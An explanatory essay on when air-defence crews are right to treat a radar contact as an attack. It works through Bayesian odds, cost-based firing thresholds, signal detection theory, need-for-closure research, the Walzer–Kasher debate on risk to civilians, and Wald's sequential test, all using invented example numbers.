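# When early commitment to a threat hypothesis is rational: deciding under lethal costs of delay

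## The decision to treat a contact as an attack

Air defence crews sometimes have to decide whether an object is attacking them before they know what it is. They call an object detected by radar or another sensor a contact, and at first they know little more than its position, speed and heading. It may be an anti-ship missile, an airliner, a drone headed elsewhere or a friendly aircraft returning home. Checking takes time, and if the contact is a missile, the crew needs those same seconds to shoot it down.

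The problem belongs partly to decision theory, which works out what a choice is worth when its outcome is uncertain, and partly to psychology. A crew that decides early that it is under attack may be doing the best it can in the time it has. It may also be escaping an uncertainty it finds hard to bear, and an outside observer may not be able to tell the difference.

In early 2024, when the Houthi movement in Yemen was firing anti-ship ballistic missiles at vessels in the Red Sea, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper of the US Navy told CBS that a destroyer captain had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason added that the ship could see such a missile one to two minutes out, so the captain has only a small part of the warning time to decide. At the speed Cooper quoted,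 about 3,000 miles an hour, the missile covers some 12 miles in 15 seconds. According to Task & Purpose, the crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, also had seconds to detect a missile, judge whether it was inbound and choose how to engage it.

Few other things in the sky move like a ballistic missile. Slower contacts usually leave more time but are easier to confuse with something harmless. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet they had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts.

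The threat hypothesis is the proposition that the contact is an attack on the crew or on those the crew protects. A miss is a failure to engage a real threat, and a false alarm is the engagement of a contact that is not a threat. With imperfect sensors, no crew can eliminate the risk of both errors. Firing at every contact would prevent misses but eventually kill a planeload of passengers, and never firing would prevent false alarms but leave the crew and those it protects undefended.

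### Belief, evidence and an invented example

Before looking closely at a particular contact, a crew has some idea of how often contacts of this sort, in this place and this week, turn out to be threats. That proportion is the base rate, or prior. The crew then gets evidence, such as the contact ignoring a radio call. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often it occurs with threats than with other contacts. Many innocent pilots fail to answer the radio, so silence is weaker evidence than it seems. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of the evidence if the contact is a threat by its probability if the contact is not. The posterior is the belief that results from combining the prior with the evidence.

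The combination is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes this odds form of Bayes' theorem among the principal rules for weighing evidence, and for a single contact it comes to one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The calculations from here on use a small example with invented numbers that don't describe any real sensor or ship. The crew can take a "look" at a contact, which means gathering one more piece of evidence, such as a radio call, an identification query or a few more seconds of track. A look comes out threat-like with probability 0.8 if the contact is a threat and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a threat-like look is therefore 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

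Suppose the crew starts with a belief of 0.2 that the contact is a threat, which is odds of 1 to 4. One threat-like look multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 0.5. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such contacts, 20 are threats and 80 are harmless. The look comes out threat-like for 80 percent of the threats, which is 16 contacts, and for 20 percent of the harmless contacts, which is also 16. Half of the 32 contacts that look like threats are therefore threats. This is a smaller share than people tend to expect from a test that is right four times in five, because harmless contacts are so much more common that false alarms are as frequent as correct detections.

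A reassuring look has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and would lower the initial belief of 0.2 to about 0.06. One threat-like look and one reassuring look cancel out and leave the crew's belief at 0.2. Multiplying the ratios assumes that each look provides new information, so repeated queries to the same dead transponder count as one look.

The example also assigns a loss to each outcome: 1 for engaging a harmless aircraft, 4 for a missile that hits, and 0 for shooting down a real missile or leaving a harmless aircraft alone. It assumes for now that an interceptor always works. The units are arbitrary. The ratio of 4 to 1 keeps the arithmetic easy and is not a judgment about the worth of a ship's crew relative to the people aboard an airliner.

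Taking more looks at a contact makes the classification more accurate but delays it, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. A crew that takes one look will classify 80 percent of contacts correctly. If it takes three looks and goes with the majority, it gets about 90 percent right, and with five looks about 94 percent. The fourth and fifth looks together add less than half as much accuracy as the second and third, but take just as long. At five seconds a look, three looks would use all of the destroyer captain's 15 seconds. The same tradeoff appears in evidence accumulation models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes these as models in which a decision comes when a running total of noisy evidence reaches a set boundary.

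### Acting on the hypothesis and closing the mind to it

"Commitment" can mean two things, and a crew can do either without the other. Commitment to act means behaving as if the threat hypothesis were true, for example by firing, whatever the crew's degree of belief. Closure of belief means no longer revising the hypothesis when new evidence arrives.

In the invented example, the crew has had one threat-like look, and its belief that the contact is a threat stands at 0.5. Suppose there is no time for another look before the shot. If the crew holds fire, it has an even chance of losing 4, an expected loss of 2. If it fires, it has an even chance of losing 1, an expected loss of 0.5. The crew should therefore fire, even though it is undecided about whether the contact is a missile.

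Now suppose the crew can still destroy the interceptor in flight, and two more looks, both reassuring, come in while it is on its way. The crew's belief that the contact is an attack falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to about 0.06. Letting the interceptor run now has an expected loss of about 0.94, against about 0.24 for aborting, so the crew should abort even though it was right to fire. A crew that had stopped updating its belief at launch would let the interceptor run despite the same two looks. Committing to an action can therefore be the best choice even when it would be a mistake to stop updating the belief behind it.

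Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, draws a related distinction between belief and "acceptance", and argues that both guide action. Practical pressure can make it reasonable for a person to accept a proposition in one context and decline to accept it in another. A watch officer might in this sense accept "this is a missile" when deciding to fire, but decline to accept it an hour later when writing the report on what the contact was. Bratman also holds that acceptance is more than supposition or pretence, which fits this case because the officer actually fires.

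The distinction between belief and action also matters when judging a shot afterwards. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, separate errors of belief, where the available evidence does not fully justify what someone thinks, from errors of choice. A choice can be an error given what the person knew at the time, or only in light of what turned out to be true. They give the example of a gamble that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses one dollar. Someone who takes it knowing the exact odds expects to lose, and usually does, but has still chosen well. If a crew fires when it puts the probability of an attack at 0.5, and destroys a harmless aircraft, its choice was an error only in light of what turned out to be true, however terrible the result. Closure of belief is a different kind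 of fault, because the crew does not change its opinion as the evidence changes.

*The Need for Closure*, psychologist Arie Kruglanski's overview of research on closed-mindedness, much of it his own, suggests an objection to drawing the line so sharply. It argues that people could not form judgments or make decisions without some closing of the mind. If that is right, a crew may be unable to fire without first settling on what it is firing at. The claim is too strong as a matter of logic, since the crew in the example reached a decision at even odds. But it may often be true of people, which experiments could test. Attention is also limited, so a crew with ten contacts cannot keep watching all of them and may do well to stop checking one. But a decision to stop searching falls short of closure of belief, which would also mean disregarding new evidence that arrives unsought.

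### The need for closure

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define the need for closure as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. The desire is "nonspecific", meaning that any answer will satisfy it. Its strength varies between people as a stable trait, and situations can also raise or lower it. Brizi (2020), in the encyclopedia entry *Need for Closure*, quotes Kruglanski's later definition, a desire for "any firm answer", and describes a scale from a strong need for closure to a strong wish to avoid closure. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, introduced a questionnaire for the trait that covers desire for predictability, preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and close-mindedness.

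An officer with a high need for closure wants any answer that ends the uncertainty, and "airliner" does that as well as "missile". The need for closure can therefore lead the officer to dismiss a real threat too soon as easily as to fire too soon, depending on which answer comes to mind first. Fear of being hit, or a wish to have been right about an earlier warning, would create a need for one specific conclusion instead.

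Kruglanski and Webster derive the effects of the need for closure from two tendencies. Urgency is the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, which leads to "seizing" on an answer. Permanence is the inclination to keep closure for as long as possible, which leads to "freezing" on the answer already reached. Seizing gives way to freezing when a belief turns "from hesitant conjecture to a subjectively firm 'fact'" (quoted in Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition*, 2016). A high need for closure usually shortens the search before that moment, and afterward it makes the person hold on to the answer. An earlier paper, Kruglanski and Freund's *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (1983), described freezing as becoming less aware of plausible alternatives and of evidence that does not fit.

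In the terms used above, freezing is motivated closure of belief. Seizing is harder to classify. It leads to an earlier decision, but there are also several good reasons to decide early, so a quick shot is poor evidence that the need for closure influenced the decision.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, use a model to show more generally that a person's strong lean towards avoiding the worse of two errors reveals very little about the person's thinking. The lean grows if the person thinks the dangerous state more likely, thinks the worse error more harmful, or becomes more confident that one error is worse than the other at all. Different combinations of these beliefs can produce the same behaviour. A captain who fires early may have already thought an attack likely, may expect a hit on the ship to do very great harm, or may have concluded that the ship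 is now in a shooting war and peacetime caution no longer applies. A wish to end the uncertainty is another possible reason, but behaviour alone could not identify the captain's reason even without that possibility.

Time pressure makes it harder to separate the motive for deciding quickly from the justification, because it strengthens both. Kruglanski's overview lists it, along with fatigue and noise, among the conditions that can cause closed-mindedness, and all three are present on a warship under attack. But a shortage of time is also the best reason to decide quickly. *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better* points out, in discussing laboratory studies, that hurrying people taxes their mental capacity as well as changing what they want, so an experiment that relies on time pressure alone may be unable to separate the two effects.

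A 1987 experiment by Mayseless and Kruglanski, which Strojny and colleagues describe, measured something close to a crew's looks at a contact. People had to identify digits that appeared briefly on a screen, and could repeat the exposure to make sure. As expected, people in whom the experimenters induced a need for closure took fewer looks than those induced to avoid it. But Strojny and colleagues note that the count mixes two tendencies. Someone who stops early may have seized on an answer sooner, or may have formed one at the usual time and then declined to check it.

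A slow decision does not rule out a need for closure either. Strojny and colleagues also review cases in which the usual pattern reversed. Shoppers with a high need for closure looked for more information before deciding between two unfamiliar brands, apparently because they had no ready opinion to seize on. An officer facing an unfamiliar kind of contact might keep querying it for the same reason, though findings about shoppers may not apply in a ship's operations room.

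## How unequal costs and base rates set the firing threshold

To blame an early shot on a wish for closure, we first need to know how much evidence a crew without that wish would have required before firing. This amount is easiest to work out when the crew can get no more evidence and can only fire or hold fire, so for now we ignore the option of waiting for another look.

Call the crew's posterior p. With the invented example's losses of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, firing has an expected loss of 1 − p and holding fire an expected loss of 4p. Firing has the lower of the two when p is above 0.2. This is the firing threshold, the posterior above which engaging has a lower expected cost than the alternatives. For any pair of costs the formula is

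firing threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The cost of an error here is how much worse it is than the right choice for the same contact. If the interceptor stopped only three missiles in four, firing at a missile would prevent an expected loss of 3 instead of 4, and the threshold would rise to 0.25.

The firing threshold falls a long way even when missing a real threat is only modestly worse than firing on a harmless contact. It is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, 0.2 when missing the threat is 4 times as bad, and just under 0.05 when it is 20 times as bad. McKay and Efferson prove that as the gap between the errors grows, the confidence a person needs before acting falls steeply at first and then levels off. A captain can therefore be right to fire at a contact that is probably harmless, even if he thinks a hit on the ship would be only modestly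 worse than the loss of an airliner.

The base rate comes in through Bayes' theorem. Combining the theorem with the threshold gives the strength of evidence the crew needs:

required likelihood ratio = prior odds against a threat × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a crew is in quiet waters, where 1 contact in 20 is a threat, a base rate of 0.05. The odds against a threat are 19 to 1, so the evidence must favour a threat by at least 19 × 1/4, or 4.75 to 1, before the crew fires. One threat-like look, with a likelihood ratio of 4, falls just short. It raises the crew's belief only to about 0.17, so they should hold fire. A second raises it to about 0.46, and they should fire. In the middle of an attack, where half of all contacts are threats, the prior odds are even and a ratio of 0.25 is enough. One reassuring look has exactly that ratio and leaves the belief at 0.2, where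 firing and holding fire have the same expected loss.

McKay and Efferson describe an airport guard who ignores the base rate. The guard looks for a style of dress, supposing that 99 percent of terrorists and 20 percent of other people share it. The likelihood ratio is about 5, so a guard who screens whenever the evidence favours terrorism stops everyone dressed that way. But even if one person in ten were a terrorist, an absurdly high rate, the odds that a passenger dressed that way was a terrorist would be only 0.55 to 1. A guard who takes the base rate into account, and screens only when terrorism is more likely than not, stops nobody. That rule makes far fewer errors, but it is useless because it never catches a terrorist, so counting all errors equally can amount to ignoring a rare danger.

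### Overlapping evidence

A look in the example has only two results, but real evidence comes in degrees. An aircraft can be slightly too low or much too fast. Signal detection theory handles this kind of evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to yes-or-no diagnoses in many fields, including the question "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" The paper illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In the illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Because the ranges overlap, a doctor who measures 25 cannot be sure whether the eye is diseased, and no cut-off avoids every error.

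A model of the crew's decision could combine a contact's speed, height, heading and radio silence into one score. Scores for harmless contacts form a bell curve around a low average, and those for threats form another around a higher average. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which the crew fires. Sensitivity depends on the sensors and the skill of the people reading them, whereas the crew or someone else chooses the criterion.

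Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer screening. If radiologists follow up every woman whose probability of cancer is above 5 percent, they catch 80 percent of cancers and alarm 20 percent of healthy women. If they lower the cut-off to 2 percent, they catch 95 percent of cancers but alarm half of the healthy women. Under both policies d′ is between 1.6 and 1.7, so the lower cut-off makes the radiologists more lenient but no better at telling the two groups apart.

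The best criterion follows from the required likelihood ratio. Take two bell curves of equal width, with the harmless contacts averaging 0 and the threats averaging d′. The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the threat curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve, which works out as exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to the required ratio and solving for x gives

criterion = d′/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio) / d′

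One look in the invented example corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. Suppose the crew's score has a slightly higher d′ of 2. At a base rate of 0.05, the required ratio is 4.75 and the best criterion is about 1.78. About 59 percent of threats and 4 percent of harmless contacts score above this criterion. Out of 1,000 contacts, 50 are threats and 950 are harmless, so the crew fires at about 29 threats and 36 harmless contacts. About 55 percent of its firings are therefore at harmless contacts, even though it follows the best rule available to it.

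### Wrongful firings by an unbiased crew

That crew misses 21 threats, and its losses total about 120. A crew that tried to make as few errors as possible would fire only if the likelihood ratio was at least 19. It would shoot at only 6 harmless contacts but miss 34 threats. It would make 40 errors instead of nearly 60, but its losses would be higher, at about 140.

Error counts can even mislead about whether a crew leans toward firing or holding fire. Signal detection researchers measure this lean by c, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves. Brandtzæg and Biegler (2020), in *On bias, signal detection, and sequential sampling*, point out that comparing the number of false alarms with the number of misses can indicate a lean in one direction while c indicates the opposite. The crew in the example looks trigger-happy because it makes more false alarms than misses,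 but its criterion lies 0.78 above the midpoint, on the reluctant side. Harmless contacts are so common that even a reluctant crew fires on many of them.

If the crew moves to waters where half of all contacts are threats, its best criterion drops to about 0.31, and it fires at 95 percent of threats and 38 percent of harmless contacts. That false alarm rate is ten times the earlier one, but only 28 percent of the crew's firings now hit harmless contacts, about half the earlier share. Someone who looked only at that share would think the crew had become more careful, when it actually fires much more readily.

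Many wrongful firings alone neither prove nor rule out that an operator is biased. If the crew in quiet waters had put its criterion at the midpoint, 78 percent of its firings would have hit harmless contacts and its losses would have been about 180. To distinguish this crew from the one that chose the best criterion, an investigator needs the base rate and the quality of the evidence as well as the record of shots. An investigator needs the same information to judge a machine whose alerts are mostly false because threats are rare.

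When danger lasts and decisions repeat, greater danger can justify waiting for a stronger signal before responding, contrary to the usual conclusion. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show this in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, using a model of an animal that must build up its energy reserves before it can breed. When it senses a possible predator, it can run, which uses energy, or keep feeding, which is fatal if the predator is real. When they raised the probability of danger at every step from 0.05 to 0.2, the best policy was to require a stronger signal before running. Running only delays feeding until an equally dangerous time, and constant running would drain the animal's reserves. When running used no energy, greater danger again justified running at a weaker signal.

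A ship's interceptors are also a reserve. If firing each one added 0.5 to the crew's expected later losses, whether or not the contact was a threat, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The parallel with an animal's energy reserve is loose, because holding fire doesn't add missiles the way feeding adds energy. Still, a sustained attack could make a crew less willing to fire at doubtful contacts while also making each contact more likely to be a threat.

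### Error management and the smoke detector

Evolutionary psychologists have used the same mathematics to explain why people often err on the safe side. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000. According to the theory, natural selection favoured a lean towards the less harmful of two errors when one was consistently more harmful than the other over evolutionary history. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) gives the example of an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. There are nine sticks for every snake, and moving away from a stick costs 1 unit. If overlooking a snake also cost 1, the animal should demand evidence favouring a snake by 9 to 1. If it cost 50, a ratio of about 0.18 would be enough. Because sticks were nine times as common to begin with, the animal should then move away even when the odds are 50 to 1 that it is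 looking at a stick. The paper describes the stick in this case as "over five times more likely" than the snake, but that figure reflects only the evidence.

The physician Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept frequent false alarms from a smoke detector to be sure of being warned of a real fire. In an example from *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. The threshold is the first number divided by the second, since the animal uses the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. Nesse concludes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises right at the threshold, and clearer signs of a lion would bring the overall share down. Similarly, four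 in five of the crew's firings are wrong when the evidence only just reaches the threshold, compared with 55 percent overall.

Nesse limits the principle to responses whose downsides are small compared with the danger. Sounding an alarm or sending the crew to battle stations fits that description much better than launching a missile at what may be an airliner, so the principle supports going on alert early more strongly than firing early. Nesse also notes that better information can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe. If its d′ were 3 instead of 2, a crew using the best criterion for quiet waters would engage 42 of the 50 threats and only 21 harmless contacts.

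None of this requires anyone to believe something false. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", which treats committing to act and believing as the same thing. McKay and Efferson object that cautious behaviour can come from accurate beliefs. They imagine a man who will approach a woman if he thinks his chance of success is above 1 percent, and who correctly believes it is 2 percent. He approaches every woman he meets and fails 98 percent of the time, as he expects.

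The disagreement matters most for cases like the perception of approaching sounds. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, the psychologist Neuhoff found that people judge a sound growing louder to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. Haselton and Nettle think evolution favoured this error because it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and then choose to get ready early. A distorted estimate helps only if something prevents an accurate one, for example if the necessary brain circuitry would take too many resources. They conclude that error management theory can explain distorted beliefs only with such a constraint, and otherwise reduces to ordinary decision theory.

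Distorted beliefs could do harm on a ship. Suppose a radar operator thinks there is a 0.1 chance of an attack but reports 0.25 because a miss would be so bad. The captain fires because 0.25 exceeds the firing threshold of 0.2. But that threshold already allows for the harm of a miss, so the same harm has been counted twice. At the operator's actual estimate of 0.1, firing has an expected loss of 0.9, against 0.4 for holding fire.

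Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they need before believing something, and learn from experience and culture which errors are costly. Fox accepts that people may inherit biases in perception, but thinks they learn their biases about matters the senses cannot settle. The senses cannot settle whether a radar contact is hostile, so on this account training that emphasizes the danger of misses might make a crew too ready to believe in attacks. Fox's main evidence is that such biases tend to appear in people who have reason to care about the costs and to be absent in others. But we would expect the same pattern if people's beliefs were accurate and only their actions were cautious.

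The experiment by Efferson and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. Unequal payoffs shifted people's choices towards the error with the smaller loss, while a prompt meant to activate an evolved tendency to see agents at work had no detectable effect. The payoff effect shows that people can become cautious simply because they know what is at stake, but one ineffective prompt is weak evidence against evolved biases in general.

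### The cost ratio is a moral choice

Someone has to set the two costs, because radar data can't determine how a crew should weigh its own lives against those of airline passengers. A dispute about soldiers fighting among civilians, which began after Israel's 2008–2009 war in Gaza, bears on this choice. In *Israel: Civilians & Combatants*, the philosophers Margalit and Walzer (2009) criticized the military ethics of the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality*, a later legal critique, attributes to Margalit and Walzer the view that a commander should weigh expected harm to civilians as if they were citizens of the commander's own state.

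Kasher and Yadlin replied in a 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books, denying that they put the safety of their own soldiers before that of the other side's civilians. They argued that a state is responsible for everyone in a territory it effectively controls. Elsewhere, its army must make real efforts to spare civilians, and they cited more than 150,000 warning phone calls in Gaza. Once the army has made those efforts, the state in their view has no justification for putting its troops in further danger. A soldier is a "citizen in uniform", and in Israel often a conscript, so the state owes the soldier a reason for the risks it imposes.

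Margalit and Walzer answered, in the same exchange, that an attacking army never controls the ground it is attacking, or it would not need to attack. Warnings are not enough either, because some people are too old or sick to leave, or stay to look after those who are. The army has to find out whether civilians have gone, and this will probably put soldiers at risk. When soldiers impose risks on civilians, the civilians' citizenship is irrelevant. This claim is limited to risks that soldiers impose. In a later reply to another critic, they denied that the United States owes Afghans the health care or police protection it owes its own citizens.

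Kasher and Yadlin (2016) resumed the argument in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, rejecting the charge that they allow soldiers "zero risk". Ground combat always involves danger, they wrote, and the choice is between "justified" and "excessive" risk. In their view, danger that comes with fighting the enemy is justified, but extra danger taken on only to reduce harm to civilians needs a special justification, which they did not find in the cases they discussed. They also thought Walzer's standard, that soldiers should accept "some risk", was too vague because each commander would interpret it differently.

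In *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, Walzer (2016) argued that Kasher and Yadlin would have soldiers accept no extra danger at all. But they also accept proportionality, the rule against harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and sometimes the only attack that satisfies it is more dangerous for the soldiers. They must therefore give up proportionality or accept some risk to soldiers. Kasher and Yadlin can partly answer this because they count soldiers' safety as part of the military gain. That makes the conflict rarer, but it could eliminate it only if soldiers' safety outweighed any number of civilian deaths. Walzer conceded that "some risk" is imprecise, but thought it would be presumptuous for philosophers to offer officers anything more exact.

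Not all of this applies to a warship. The passengers on an airliner are not sheltering an enemy and have not ignored a warning to leave. If the ship is guarding a port, a miss may kill civilians too. But a crew must still decide how much danger to accept for the sake of strangers, and on that question Walzer's answer seems better. A crew that accepted no danger for strangers would give false alarms no weight, so its threshold would be zero and it would fire at everything. Any higher threshold leaves the crew in some danger for the sake of strangers. Kasher and Yadlin could call that danger part of the mission, since avoiding airliners is part of a warship's job, but then their "justified" risk already includes some risk taken to protect civilians.

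How much is still open. Suppose the costs are reversed, so that a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 4. This might be reasonable if the worst the crew feared was a small drone that could damage an antenna, and the contact was flying along an airliner's route. The threshold becomes 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. For 1,000 contacts with a base rate of 0.05 and a d′ of 2, the choice of costs has these effects:

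| Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Firing threshold | Required likelihood ratio | Threats engaged | Threats missed | Harmless contacts engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 29 | 21 | 36 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 19 | 16 | 34 | 6 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.8 | 76 | 6 | 44 | 1 |

Reversing the costs, with the same sensors and the same accurate beliefs, spares about 35 harmless aircraft and lets through about 23 more threats. A captain with 15 seconds cannot work out whether that exchange is fair, so somebody has to settle the ratio before the contact appears. Kasher and Yadlin's demand for a common rule is persuasive on this point, even for someone who prefers Walzer's view of what the rule should require.

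The ratio also affects how long the crew must look. At a base rate of 0.05, two looks in a row that suggest a threat are enough to pass a threshold of 0.2, but passing 0.8 takes four. At five seconds a look, the captain would run out of time before the fourth.

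## How long to keep looking when time has a price

The firing threshold applies when a crew can get no more evidence. Usually it can get more, so it can look again instead of firing or dismissing the contact. Another look may prevent an error, but it takes time that the crew could use for other contacts. Suppose for now that every look does the same harm through delay, whether or not the contact is a threat. This is a simplification, since delaying a response to a possible incoming missile leads to deaths only if the threat is real.

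### Wald's stopping rule

The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out the standard rule for this problem during the Second World War, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. His colleagues Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis introduced him to the problem, according to *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks* by Moehlis, Brown and colleagues. George Barnard found the same rule independently in Britain, and Alan Turing's group at Bletchley Park used it in breaking the German navy's Enigma code.

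Under Wald's rule, the sequential probability ratio test, the crew sets an upper boundary above 1 and a lower boundary below 1 before looking. It starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new look. The crew treats the contact as a threat if the running ratio reaches the upper boundary, dismisses it if the ratio reaches the lower boundary, and keeps looking while the ratio stays between the two.

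In the invented example, a threat-like look multiplies the ratio by 4 and a reassuring look divides it by 4. The ratio therefore depends only on the lead, meaning how many more looks have come out one way than the other. A crew with boundaries of 16 and 1/16 stops as soon as either answer is two looks ahead. With even prior odds, the results are:

| Lead at which the crew stops | Boundaries | Wrong decisions | Average number of looks | Looks needed for the same accuracy if the crew fixes the number in advance |
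|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 1/4 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 and 1/16 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 64 and 1/64 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 11 |

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, derives exact formulas for looks of this kind. A crew that stops at a lead of two has odds of 16 to 1 in favour of its answer, so it is wrong once in 17 times. Wald showed that the average final lead equals the average number of looks times the average gain per look. Each look moves the lead towards the right answer by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The final lead is two towards the right answer 16 times in 17 and two towards the wrong answer once, so it averages about 1.76. The average number of looks is therefore 1.76 / 0.6, or about 2.9.

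Compared with taking a fixed number of looks, the crew saves time on the easy contacts. The first two looks agree 68 percent of the time, and the crew can then stop. It needs to keep looking only when they disagree, and it spends the saved time on those harder contacts.

The best lead to stop at depends on how much loss each look adds through delay. Suppose either error is a loss of 1. If each look adds 0.05, stopping at a lead of two gives the lowest expected total loss, about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a lead of one and 0.26 for a lead of three. If each look adds 0.01, a lead of three is best. If each look adds more than about 0.07, the crew should go with the first look, and above 0.3 it should guess without looking.

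When the losses are unequal, the two boundaries are no longer the same distance from the start. Suppose a false alarm has the original loss of 1, a miss has the original loss of 4, and each look adds a loss of 0.1. The crew should fire as soon as the threat-like looks are one ahead, but dismiss the contact only when the reassuring looks are two ahead. A single reassuring look only lowers the crew's belief in a threat to the firing threshold, where another look is especially valuable.

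How long to look also depends on the prior. Suppose a crew in quiet waters, where the base rate of threats is 0.05, wants odds of 16 to 1 before deciding either way. The odds are already 19 to 1 against a threat, so the crew can dismiss the contact without a look. It would need a lead of five to treat the contact as a threat. A quick dismissal that looks careless can therefore be a sound application of Wald's rule.

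### Why no other rule needs fewer looks

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other rule that makes no more errors of either kind needs at least as many looks on average as this one, both when the contact is a threat and when it is harmless. *The sequential probability ratio test* calls the result "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected some rule to need fewer looks at threats by taking more at harmless contacts.

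Moehlis and colleagues sketch a proof in which they assign a penalty to each look and each kind of error, then average the total penalty. For any base rate of threats, there are penalties that give Wald's rule the lowest average total of all rules. If a rival rule makes no more errors of either kind, its average penalty for errors is no higher than that of Wald's rule. Its total is no lower, so it must take at least as many looks on average. This average is over a mixture of threats and harmless contacts. But the argument works for every mixture, including those that are almost entirely threats or almost entirely harmless, so the rival can't take fewer looks on average for either kind of contact.

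Wald's boundaries stay constant however long the crew has been looking. A crew with a lead of one after thirteen looks has the same belief as a crew with a lead of one after three, can expect the same kind of evidence, and faces the same risk from taking another look. It can't undo the delay from the ten extra looks, so that delay has no bearing on whether to take another.

Slow decisions are therefore as accurate as quick ones. A lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1 whether the crew reaches it in two looks or in ten. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, prove a general version of this for continuous evidence. Accuracy is unrelated to decision time if the boundaries are constant, and later decisions are less accurate if the boundaries fall. So an experimenter can learn something about a person's boundaries by comparing the accuracy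 of fast and slow answers.

The theorem assumes that looks are independent and all of the same kind, and that the crew knows how informative they are. If the crew is unsure how informative they are, its best boundaries can change with time even when the danger of waiting stays constant. *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion* (Ekström and Vaicenavicius, 2018) studies an observer who must decide whether a noisy signal is trending up or down without knowing how steep the trend is. Except when only two trends are possible, further observation changes the observer's belief less and less. This makes looking less worthwhile, so the observer should settle for less certainty. A crew that has queried a contact many times and is still unsure what it is might reasonably conclude that its sensors can't settle the question.

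### Continuous evidence

Radar can update a track many times in the course of one of the example's looks, and each update carries little information. Moehlis and colleagues show that as looks become shorter and weaker, Wald's test turns into the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. They take logarithms, so that the crew adds up evidence instead of multiplying ratios. The running total x then changes according to

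dx = m dt + s dW

In a short time dt, the total changes by a steady amount, m dt, plus a random amount, s dW, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The drift m is the average rate at which evidence builds up. It is positive for threats and negative for harmless contacts, and its magnitude is larger for a clear track than for a poor one.

The decision comes when x reaches a boundary, and the prior determines where x starts. If x is the logarithm of the odds of a threat, then

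starting point = ln(prior odds of a threat)

boundaries = ± ln((1 − error rate) / error rate)

A crew that accepts one error in 17 has boundaries at about 2.8 and −2.8. With even prior odds, it starts at 0. In quiet waters, it starts at −2.9, already past the lower boundary, which is why it could dismiss the contact without looking.

These quantities help describe different kinds of haste. A crew with close boundaries is quick both to fire and to dismiss a threat, while one that starts near the upper boundary is quick to fire but slow to dismiss.

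The model also includes non-decision time, which is the time it takes to perceive the evidence and carry out the response. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015), in *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, trained two monkeys to choose between two targets using shapes that appeared every quarter of a second as evidence. Shapes that appeared in the last 270 milliseconds before one monkey's response, or the last 180 before the other's, had almost no influence on the choice. On a ship, non-decision time includes giving the order and launching the interceptor. If that takes five seconds, a captain with 15 seconds has time for two of the example's looks instead of three.

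### What a deadline changes

Wald's rule keeps the average number of looks low but sets no limit on the number for any one contact. If a crew waits for a lead of two, about a third of contacts take at least four looks, which would already be too many for the destroyer captain, and one in ten take at least six.

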